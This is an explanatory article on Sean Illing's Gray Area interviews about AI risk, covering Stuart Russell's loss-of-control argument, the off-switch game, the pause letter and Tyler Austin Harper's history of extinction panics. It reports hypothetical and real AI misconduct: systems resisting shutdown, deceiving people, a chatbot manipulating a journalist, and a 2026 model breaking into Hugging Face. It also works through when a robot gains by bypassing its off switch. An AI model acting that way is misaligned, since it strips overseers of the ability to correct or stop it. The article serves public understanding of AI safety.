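# Sean Illing's Gray Area interviews on existential and catastrophic risk from AI

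## Sean Illing, his podcast and its first conversations about AI

Sean Illing is an American journalist who hosts *The Gray Area*, a philosophy podcast from the news site Vox. In May 2023 he spoke with the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's idea of themselves. Later that year he began asking guests whether advanced AI could escape human control, end humanity or replace it. He discussed losing control of AI and pausing its development with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and earlier panics about human extinction with the literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper. He later spoke with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two Vox colleagues, Julia Longoria and Sigal Samuel, about AI as humanity's successor and as an object of faith.

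### A political theorist who interviews people

Illing earned a doctorate in political science and philosophy at Louisiana State University in 2014. His speaker page for the Tulane Book Festival lists his field as political theory, the branch of political science that studies ideas about power, freedom and legitimate rule. He taught politics and philosophy as an adjunct, found few permanent jobs available, and joined Vox in 2016 to write interviews.

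Illing wrote *The Paradox of Democracy: Free Speech, Open Media, and Perilous Persuasion* (2022) with Zac Gershberg, who teaches journalism and media studies at Idaho State University. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of sean illing* summarizes their argument that democracy, meaning majority rule and public participation, does not necessarily produce liberal democracy, which also includes rights for minorities. They also argue that some of what makes democracy possible can weaken its liberal commitments. Having written that book, Illing has reason to ask his guests on AI who gets to decide about a technology and how its makers win the public over.

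The other strand in his work is the philosophy of how to live. In 2022 he ran a series called *The Philosophers*, with episodes on Albert Camus and despair, on loneliness and totalitarianism, and on American pragmatism with Cornel West. Readers of Camus use "existential" for the problem of finding meaning in a life that has no inherent meaning, while people who study AI risk use it for the survival of the species. Illing's AI episodes cover both subjects, so a listener who expects only the second will find some of them off topic.

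### From *The Ezra Klein Show* to *The Gray Area*

*The Gray Area* is the third name of one podcast feed. Apple's listing for Vox's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* shows the feed as active since 2016, and the listing's web address still contains "the-ezra-klein-show". Ezra Klein, a co-founder of Vox, interviewed guests on the show until he left for *The New York Times*. Vox then renamed the programme *Vox Conversations* and later relaunched it with two new hosts. According to the Vox press release, Illing hosted on Mondays and Jamil Smith, a senior correspondent, hosted every other Thursday, with guest hosts in between.

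The podcast introduced its present name in a two-minute trailer on 11 October 2022. Vox's *Introducing The Gray Area* (2022) gives the motto as "Resist certainty, embrace ambiguity" and says the makers do not pretend to have the answers. Two days later, Illing released an hour-long conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who held that a more scientific approach to politics would make many social problems easier to solve. According to the episode notes from Vox (2022), Illing challenged him on this, and the two went on to discuss the limits of both politics and science. They were already debating how far technical thinking reaches into human affairs seven months before the O'Gieblyn episode.

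Some episodes in the feed of *The Gray Area* are not Illing interviews, because the feed is older than his tenure and colleagues still stand in for him. Samuel guest-hosted in January and April 2023, long before she appeared as his guest. In the summer of 2026 another Vox journalist, Miles Bryan, led the programme's conversation about why public opinion had turned against AI.

### What each version of an interview can prove

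An episode is typically a recorded conversation of a little under an hour. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Gray Area with Sean Illing* lists running times of 46 to 60 minutes for episodes from the winter of 2022–23. Vox has often published a shorter text version. It also offers transcripts, according to the programme page for Vox's *The Gray Area*, and by 2026 it was putting new episodes on YouTube.

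These versions are useful as evidence for different things. Kristen Ghodsee, a scholar whom Illing interviewed before he had the podcast, praised his condensing in *Thanks to Sean Illing at* (2018). She wrote that they had talked on the phone for a whole hour and that he had turned it into something short and readable. Most of that hour is therefore missing from the published text. An edited text is good evidence that a guest made the point Vox printed, but poor evidence that Illing let a claim pass, since he may have objected in a part he cut.

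In *My interview with the amazing Sean Illing for the Gray Area podcast*, written after a later appearance, Ghodsee directed readers to both a transcript and the full recording. A full transcript preserves the order of the conversation and the follow-up questions but not the tone, so a written "sure" could be agreement or politeness. The recording settles most such doubts, but producers edit recordings, so a point missing from the finished episode may still have come up in the studio.

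Episode notes are the weakest record. They give the date, the guest and the subjects, and they usually list related books and articles. Vox's producers write the notes, and a reader can't tell from the list who brought up a work or whether that person agreed with it.

### The terms

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Daniel Filan, on *AXRP*, a podcast for AI-risk researchers, similarly describes an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails what humanity could become. That could happen without extinction, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

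A **catastrophic risk** is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, such as an engineered epidemic that kills tens of millions. It differs from an existential risk in the possibility of recovery, not in the number of deaths. A person can think extinction from AI is far-fetched and still, without contradiction, expect AI to help cause a catastrophe, so it matters which risk a guest is denying.

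**Superintelligence** is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A **large language model** is an AI trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. The models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, are familiar examples.

The **alignment problem** is how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, said his field aims for advanced AIs that "do a particular thing and don't destroy the world as a side-effect". He credited the name "AI alignment" to Stuart Russell, who joined Illing in September 2023.

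Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to reduce the average waiting time of its registered patients. Complicated cases wait longest, so the system stops registering them. The average falls, but the sickest people go home untreated. This involves no malfunction or malice. The system improved the number the staff gave it, but that number was only a proxy for what they wanted. In a hospital, somebody would notice and correct the instruction. The fear about superintelligence is that a far more capable system with an equally badly specified goal would foresee the correction and prevent it. That outcome, in which people can no longer correct or switch off the AI systems they depend on, is called **loss of control**.

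### Meghan O'Gieblyn on humans and machines

Vox released Illing's 53-minute interview with O'Gieblyn on 8 May 2023. The notes to Vox's *Being human in the age of AI* (2023) open with the question "Will AI change what it means to be human?" and list as subjects the power of metaphor in describing what people are, the transhumanist movement, and what people want when they seek companionship in a chatbot. This account of the discussion relies only on those notes, which include none of the exchanges, so it can't show how Illing worded his questions or whether he disagreed. O'Gieblyn had already made her argument at length in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), and the reasoning below comes from that book.

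She starts there with the habit of describing the mind as software and the brain as the hardware that runs it. The comparison was convenient at first because it let researchers study thinking as information processing and set aside the awkward question of what experience is. Then people also began to apply it in reverse, saying that a program learns, remembers or understands, and those words kept some of the meaning they have when used about a person. After decades of borrowing in both directions, people judge whether a machine has a mind by using an idea of mind that comes partly from machines.

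O'Gieblyn sees modern engineers as repeating an older pattern by building machines in the image of humans, just as God made humans in his own image in Christian teaching. Questions that used to belong to theology (whether there is a soul, whether the will is free, whether anyone survives death) return as technical problems.

Several works in Vox's reading list for the episode bear on this. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which has a mind. If that account is complete, a machine with the right arrangement of parts would think as people do. The philosopher David Chalmers asked in 1995 why any amount of processing should come with inner experience at all. If he has found a real gap, fluent conversation proves very little about whether a machine has any experience. The list also has a *Washington Post*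 report from June 2022 on a Google engineer whose conversations with the company's chatbot had convinced him it was alive, a fair example of O'Gieblyn's worry.

The list also includes the closing chapters of the Book of Job, where God answers Job's complaint from a whirlwind and explains nothing. In her book, O'Gieblyn compares this to the position of people who must accept the decisions of an algorithm whose workings nobody can explain to them. This comparison comes closer to the subject of loss of control than anything else connected with the episode. Such a loss doesn't require superintelligence, because people can gradually give up their judgement to a system that seems to know better.

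Transhumanism is a movement that wants to use technology to overcome people's biological limits, including ageing and death. O'Gieblyn grew up a Christian fundamentalist, lost her faith, and found another promise of transcendence in technology, as she recounted in Nautilus' *Consciousness, Creativity, and Godlike AI*. She was drawn in by *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence and that people would merge with them. Her Bible college had taught her a strict Calvinism, in which God decides each person's salvation before birth. "We don't have a choice in our own salvation", she said of that doctrine in WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?* (2021), and she could not accept, among other things, that people would suffer forever for something they never chose.

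Meghan O'Gieblyn, who calls transhumanism religious, has believed in both Christianity and transhumanism. *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism with Meghan O'Gieblyn* (2024), a later interview in The Nation, discusses the parallels between transhumanist hopes and Christian stories of resurrection, even though many people in the movement are firm atheists. A mind copied into a computer would outlive the body, as a soul is supposed to.

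We can learn less about the danger of AI from O'Gieblyn's argument than it may seem, at least on the technical side, because the history of an idea does not determine whether it is true. Kurzweil's forecasts could follow a Christian pattern and still come true, and the hospital's scheduling system would turn away the sick whether or not anyone called what it did "thinking". Her argument is stronger against claims that depend on the vocabulary itself, such as the claim that a chatbot must want something because it talks about wanting. It also helps to explain why people who build AI so often speak of it in terms of salvation and doom, a subject Illing returned to with Samuel three years later.

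### Other early episodes

Illing's guest on 15 May 2023, one week after O'Gieblyn, was the psychologist Paul Bloom. They spent most of the hour on Freud, mental illness and the state of psychology, but according to the notes in Vox's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* they also discussed how AI might change the field. The reading list includes the *New York Times* report of 1 May on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google and was warning of the dangers ahead. O'Gieblyn's list has nothing on Hinton, which suggests that AI danger had reached the programme by mid-May, though the notes don't include what Illing or Bloom thought of his warning.

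Between 21 November 2022 and 5 January 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's first weeks, the programme covered free markets, social media, attention, boys and men, and animal rights. None of its notes from that period mention AI risk. Illing later took an interest in other disasters as well as AI, and in June 2024 he spent an hour with the journalist Annie Jacobsen discussing how a nuclear war would unfold.

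### The episodes by date

This list keeps to conversations that Illing hosted himself. The first two are forerunners, in which AI risk was at most a side subject.

- **8 May 2023:** Meghan O'Gieblyn, essayist, on metaphor, transhumanism and chatbots as company.
- **15 May 2023:** Paul Bloom, psychologist, on the human mind, with AI as one topic among several.
- **September 2023:** Stuart Russell, computer scientist, on losing control of AI and pausing its development.
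- **26 February 2024:** Tyler Austin Harper, literary scholar, on AI and earlier extinction panics, in Vox's *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024).
- **Late 2024:** Yuval Noah Harari, historian, on AI and humanity's future.
- **2025:** Julia Longoria, Vox journalist, on the beliefs behind AI.
- **About June 2026:** Sigal Samuel, Vox journalist, on people who welcome AI as humanity's successor, in "The people who want AI to replace us", an episode of Vox's *The Gray Area*.

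## September 2023: Stuart Russell on losing control of AI and pausing its development

Illing released "Should we press pause on AI?" on 18 September 2023. In his introduction, he called AI a story that will matter in the future and admitted he was unsure what GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was doing. His guest, Stuart Russell, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's most widely read textbooks. When CNN (2023) asked Russell that May whether anyone knew how large language models work, he answered, "To a first approximation? No."

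A listener described the episode in *Stuart J Russell on should we press pause on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members were debating an AI pause that week. By the listener's timings, Illing and Russell talked about AI in general for about 22 minutes and turned to the pause at 23:10. The post leaves out Illing's questions, so it doesn't show which objections he raised or which points he granted. Russell's side is easier to reconstruct because he made his case at length elsewhere that year, most fully in his written testimony for a US Senate hearing on 25 July, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). The arguments below come from that testimony and his other interviews and papers, not from the episode.

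### The argument from misspecified objectives

Russell starts with AI researchers' definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives. For example, a programmer defines checkmate and the chess program looks for a way to reach it, or a driver enters a destination and the navigation app finds a route. Russell calls this the "standard model" and points out that economics, statistics and control theory take the same approach.

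His second premise is that people cannot state their objectives completely. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. With a navigation app, the gap between the stated objective and the real one does little harm, because a driver who sees a flooded road will ignore the directions.

The third premise is that greater capability makes a wrong objective more dangerous. A more capable machine finds more ways of reaching its objective, including ways that its designers did not think to rule out. Russell told the senators that such a system could pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about its intentions. It would not need a survival instinct to do this. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so the task itself gives it a reason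 to prevent that.

The conclusion follows for a machine that pursues one objective single-mindedly, can foresee a shutdown and has some means of preventing it. It doesn't follow for every machine with a badly chosen objective. A thermostat, for example, can't foresee a shutdown. Much of the disagreement about Russell's argument is therefore about whether real AI systems will come to resemble the machine he describes.

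Russell's present-day example was social media. Companies train their recommendation systems to maximise clicks, and Russell thinks the systems have learned to change users as well as please them, since people with extreme views click more predictably. He acknowledged that the evidence came from theoretical analysis and simulations, and he blamed the companies' secrecy for the lack of large experiments. Even if he is right about the manipulation, the systems stay on because companies profit from them, not because they protect themselves. The example supports his second premise much better than his third.

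### Goals that nobody chose

In the standard model, somebody at least picks the objective. Russell considers large language models worse in this respect. He asked CNN's readers to picture a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Developers adjust the links until the fence predicts the next word of a text well, "and then you hope for the best". Human raters then approve or reject the model's answers, which Russell compares to telling a dog it is good or bad. Nobody writes down what the system should aim for in either stage.

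The people who wrote the training text, however, had goals, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading somebody to marry them. Russell reasons that a system trained to imitate their writing may acquire something that works like those goals, because having it would make the imitation better. He expects a model to have many such "modes", much as a multilingual model has one for each language, with the conversation determining which is active. The modes need not be consistent, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

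Russell's evidence was a conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot declared its love for Roose, urged him to leave his wife, and returned to the subject after he asked for advice on buying a rake. In a 2023 interview for Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said other explanations were possible but thought the natural one was that the chatbot had a goal.

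Roose's transcript alone can't show whether the system had a goal or was imitating a lovesick character at length. The difference matters for loss of control because a goal that disappears when the conversation ends gives a system no reason to resist being switched off later. Russell feared losing control of GPT-4's successors, but he was not too worried about GPT-4 itself going rogue, because he thought language models of that generation were poor at long-term planning. He was more concerned about people misusing them, for instance to write a million personally tailored pieces of disinformation in a morning.

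### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy, set out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only purpose would be to help people get what they want. It would start out uncertain what that is and learn from what they do.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains why this uncertainty should make a machine easier to switch off. In the game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing any human check. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

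Suppose the robot calculates that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a well-informed person will allow the action if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. A robot trying to benefit the person therefore does better, by its own calculation, if it leaves the off switch alone.

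The advantage of 4 depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth 5. At four mistakes in ten it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and beyond that the robot does better to bypass the person. The advantage also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in ten |
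|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If *p* is the robot's probability that the action is good (at least one half) and *e* is the person's error rate, the advantage of waiting over acting is 10 × (1 - *p* - *e*). With these payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more refined model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same tension between the robot's uncertainty and the person's error. They also didn't think a robot should always defer. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

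Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine extremely uncertain, because a machine with no idea what people want can't pick out a useful action to propose. The paper found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too sure of itself to accept correction and one too hesitant to be useful. Another difficulty is that a machine that keeps learning what people want will become more certain over time, which will weaken its reason to defer.

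Later work has narrowed the result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person and the machine see the same facts, and proves that a machine may then have reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, if a warning light on an operator's panel is broken and only the machine has the data to show it, the operator would be rational but mistaken to stop the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The one-in-ten column shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

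A larger limitation is that the game assumes a robot that already aims to benefit the person, which is most of what solving the alignment problem would require. Russell told CNN that existing AI was not built this way and that the field would have to redevelop its theory and algorithms on a new foundation. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on this, while tens of billions of dollars went into the old approach. The game shows that a rational machine could have a reason to accept correction, but it provides no assurance that the models companies were releasing in 2023 would do so, which was a reason to call for a pause.

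### What the open letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would be public and verifiable, include "all key actors", and not apply to existing products or most AI research. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, labels for AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

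Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) lists him among the experts the institute's staff consulted while writing it, but he told CNN that he "wasn't involved in writing" it. Both statements can be true if he gave advice but drafted none of the text.

He defended the letter mostly on grounds of timing. He told the World Economic Forum that companies were moving fast and governments slowly, so a pause would let regulation catch up. His own position went further than a six-month pause. He said that companies should not build AI as capable as people unless they already knew how to keep control of it, and he compared doing otherwise to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions.

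### Objections to a pause

One objection to the pause was that nobody could enforce it, or even say which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute proposed measuring power by the amount of computation used in training, which an inspector could in principle check. It also admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, but said the pause could help build the political will for them.

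Russell told people who thought AI impossible to regulate that governments already regulate aviation, medicines, nuclear power and sandwiches. In each case the seller has to show that the product is safe, and he wanted the same rule for AI. But he conceded in his testimony that nobody knew how to write a safety test that would exclude only the systems posing an existential risk. Regulators would therefore have to either block many systems or approve some on partial evidence. Russell preferred to block them, saying "so be it" if a company could not prove its system safe. In the meantime he proposed licensing developers and immediately taking products off the market if they showed any of a short list of unacceptable behaviours, including self-replication and breaking into other computer systems.

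Critics also asked why careful companies should stop while rivals, or China, carried on. The Future of Life Institute replied that nobody wins by building a system they can't control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The first reply will persuade only those who already believe the next system might be uncontrollable. The second is better, but it applies only to a short pause, and Russell's conditions could take many years to meet. Russell told the World Economic Forum that China had announced rules requiring AI systems to output true information, which some people read as a ban on language models, since no such model could comply. That was some evidence that China would restrain its own companies. For the longer term, he wanted national regulators to coordinate so that developers could not move to the most permissive country.

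A pause would also delay AI's benefits, and critics could cite Russell's own estimates of them. He estimated that AI able to do everything people do could raise living standards everywhere to a respectable level, a gain worth about 14 quadrillion dollars in present value. He also told CNN that self-driving cars might save the 1.35 million people who die on the roads each year. If a technology could prevent all those deaths, a six-month delay would cause around 675,000 of them. However, the letter would not have stopped work on self-driving cars, and Russell denied that safety rules conflict with progress. People board aeroplanes because strict regulation has made them trustworthy. He blamed the technology industry for persuading governments otherwise. Four days before Illing's episode came out, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reported his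 complaint that the industry had held up regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens".

Others thought that the whole alarm was overblown, a charge that Tyler Austin Harper developed when he came on the programme five months later.

### After the letter

No general six-month pause followed. When the World Economic Forum's interviewer raised this with Russell in 2023, he called it "up for debate", citing the Chinese rules and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company would not be training GPT-5. But neither was the joint, verifiable halt the letter had described.

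In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Gardels recounts in the Noema Magazine essay *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. Such break-ins are on Russell's list of unacceptable behaviours, and this one fits his account of a machine pursuing an objective further than anyone intended. It is weaker evidence that such machines resist correction, since a model can break into another company's platform without preventing its own developers from switching it off.

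In a podcast that Gardels quotes, Russell described a "loss-of-control transition" after which people "no longer have a say in what happens". The essay's title states that AI has entered this transition, which is a stronger claim than Russell makes in the quoted remarks. He described an earlier transition, when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep it, and said that most of the people he talks to think this point has passed.

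He no longer blamed the problem mainly on slow governments. The heads of AI companies, he said, are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said that they would stop if everyone else did. Russell took such statements as a signal to governments to step in. One chief executive had told him that governments would not act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered such a disaster the best case.

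## February 2024: Tyler Austin Harper on panics about human extinction

Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar, studies how people's fears about the end of humanity have changed. In early 2024 he was teaching environmental studies at Bates College in Maine. *The New York Times* published his essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024) on 26 January. A month later, Vox released "A brief history of extinction panics", a 50-minute episode in which he discussed the essay with Illing. Illing's *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?* is an edited excerpt from that conversation.

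Harper came to the subject through his family. In a newsletter for The New York Times (2024), he wrote that he grew up beside Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. His grandparents refused to evacuate or even to be afraid, which still fascinates him. He isn't as calm about AI. He told Illing that its risks were real, but he objects to a particular way of fearing them.

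### Science fiction and the word "existential"

Illing began by asking Harper what stood out in the discussion of AI and existential risk. Harper answered that Silicon Valley was in the grip of "a science fiction ideology". He said that people there tend to picture the dangers through films like *The Matrix*, with its totalitarian AI, and that some suspect we already live in a simulation.

That may describe the culture fairly, but we can't tell from it, or from O'Gieblyn's religious parallels, whether the dangers are real. Harper's own history also includes H. G. Wells, a science fiction writer who foresaw the atomic bomb.

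Harper then pointed out that the term "existential risk" also covers lost potential, so anything that stopped people from settling other planets or creating digital minds could count as one. A technology executive who calls AI an existential risk isn't necessarily predicting that everyone will die.

He is right about the definition, but prominent people in the field have also spoken explicitly of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* quotes a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released in May 2023. The statement called for treating "the risk of extinction from A.I." as a global priority. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it.

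Illing complained in his introduction that people talk about AI as all or nothing. Depending on whom you read, he wrote, AI is either the end of civilisation or a shortcut to utopia, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth. He and Harper also compared beliefs about AI with religion, a theme that later guests developed.

### When worry becomes panic

Harper told Illing that an extinction panic is a period when people exaggerate a real concern and become fatalistic, certain that humanity is about to end. People who are only worried admit that they don't know how things will turn out.

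His essay opens with a dinner after a talk on climate justice, where a student asked whether she and her friends would need to buy guns. She assumed that catastrophe was coming soon and that people would live in walled communities, so the only question left was how to protect her own side. The guest speaker suggested that she worry more about growing vegetables.

The student was responding to a real problem, but Harper objects to what her certainty did to her thinking. If people are too violent and selfish to save themselves, there is no point in trying to cut emissions or negotiate treaties. Harper calls this a "perverse comfort" because it relieves people of the duty to act. It can also make the prediction come true.

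In framing the interview, Illing wrote that almost everyone could agree there were many reasons to worry, and asked at what point worry should deepen into panic. For Illing, then, panic is a stronger degree of worry that circumstances might justify. Harper's definition rules that out, because it makes being mistaken part of what "panic" means.

### The 1920s

Harper's main historical comparison is with the decade after the First World War, when people had also just lived through a pandemic and new technology was arriving quickly. In September 1924 Winston Churchill argued in an essay, "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", that humanity had become no better or wiser, yet for the first time had the tools to exterminate itself. He wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day have the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 exploded with the force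 of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. Its plutonium core was about the size of a large orange, though the whole bomb weighed more than four tonnes.

Wells had imagined atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In the 1920s he predicted that people's failure to learn from the war would lead to new wars and finally to extinction or a degradation "beyond our present understanding". The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save them from annihilation.

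People also feared machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers called robots wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, it alarmed Makoto Nishimura, a biology professor, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots to prevent that outcome. Harper sees the same fears in today's AI engineers, who worry about giving thinking machines human values and about people becoming too dependent on them.

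Harper concludes from the decade that people could still act. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and armies did not use chemical weapons on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. But the success was limited. Japan used poison gas in China, Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people with gas, and fear of retaliation probably restrained the armies in Europe at least as much as the treaty did. Still, the example shows that the worst outcome was not inevitable, which is all his argument requires.

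### Illing's objection and eighty years of survival

Illing objected that the people who panicked in the 1920s don't look crazy, given what followed. Within 25 years there had been another world war, the Holocaust and two atomic bombings. In his introduction, he had already described people at the time as "(rightly) terrified". Harper replied that humanity has now survived eight decades with nuclear weapons. In his essay, Harper makes the same point more cautiously, adding "At least for now."

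Each of them is right about part of the old forecasts. Churchill and Wells correctly predicted what weapons would be able to do, but people haven't used those weapons to destroy the species, as both men feared. As Harper points out, forecasts about machines have a worse record, since predictions that they would replace human labour failed in the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s. Some of them may only have been early.

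Survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the chance of nuclear extinction were 1% a year, humanity would still have a 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, chance of lasting 80 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%. After 80 years of survival, someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely should be only about two-thirds confident in the lower one. If the higher rate is correct, humanity is more likely than not to die out in the next 80 years. Survival does count against much higher rates, because at 5% a year the chance of lasting this long would be under 2%.

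Even this calculation may overstate the evidence from humanity's survival, because anyone able to look back will find that humanity has survived, however lucky it has been. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence. It can't remove all of it, since a nuclear war that killed a few hundred million people would have left plenty of witnesses, and no such war has happened.

But there were near misses. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Either incident could have led to war, though perhaps not to extinction.

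The nuclear record is also a poor guide to AI. Russell fears machines that could have an objective and foresee attempts to dismantle them. Warheads can do neither, so eighty years of storing them provide almost no evidence about such machines.

Harper's argument about failed forecasts is stronger. He writes that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last. That alone proves little, since only the last generation could be right, and it would leave no survivors to record the fact. Predictions that survivors could check are a fairer test. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine killed far fewer. When he died in 2026, Reason, a libertarian magazine, called him "never right but never in doubt". A record like his is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom by a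 given date, but a much weaker reason to dismiss someone who puts the chance at one in ten.

### Are AI researchers panicking?

Many of the researchers who fear extinction do speak in chances of that size, which counts as worry by Harper's own test. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

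People outside the laboratories interpret the number differently. Even a low probability of disaster, stated without panic, can be a reason to stop. Almost nobody would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, however calmly the engineer explained the estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closer to the certainty Harper describes. He wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He may be overconfident, but he had not given up, since his prediction depends on somebody building such an AI and he was campaigning to prevent that.

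Harper criticised the belief that people are "too greedy to develop A.I. slowly and safely". Many people inside the companies want help to develop it that way. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Harper's diagnosis also fits the AI case poorly because the pessimists he describes thought humanity would destroy itself by being vicious. The alignment problem would remain even if everyone developing AI were kind. His account applies better to the race between companies, where greed and rivalry matter.

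Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, for example through discriminatory systems. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), many of those worried about extinction answered that AI can cause harm now and also end the world later. These claims are logically compatible, but money and political attention are limited, so people who accept both can still disagree about where to direct them.

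### Is it an elite fear?

Harper calls extinction panics "elite panics". He argues in his essay that powerful people create and spread the fear because social change threatens their privilege. In the interview, he added that elites shape the panic while poorer people bear the harm.

We can't settle whether a fear is true by looking at who holds it. When Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, Axios reported that many people suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That motive is a good reason to check the company's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, gives similar odds.

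By 2026, polling showed that the fear was no longer confined to elites. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern.

The total of 73% needs careful reading because the question asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Someone who thinks the chance is tiny could reasonably answer "somewhat". Naming a danger also seems to raise concern about it. In an older YouGov poll, fewer people were concerned about the end of the human race in general than about several specific causes of it, including AI. Those answers are inconsistent, because the general question covers every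 specific cause.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a lower figure from a stricter question. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Perhaps the 27% don't hold the belief firmly, or perhaps they think nothing can be done, which would be the fatalism Harper warned about, without the panic. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

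If this were mainly an elite fear, it would probably also be stronger among richer people and those close to the technology. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning, found that class, income and education did not predict people's overall concern across 16 possible harms from AI. In a separate YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, against 41% of all Americans.

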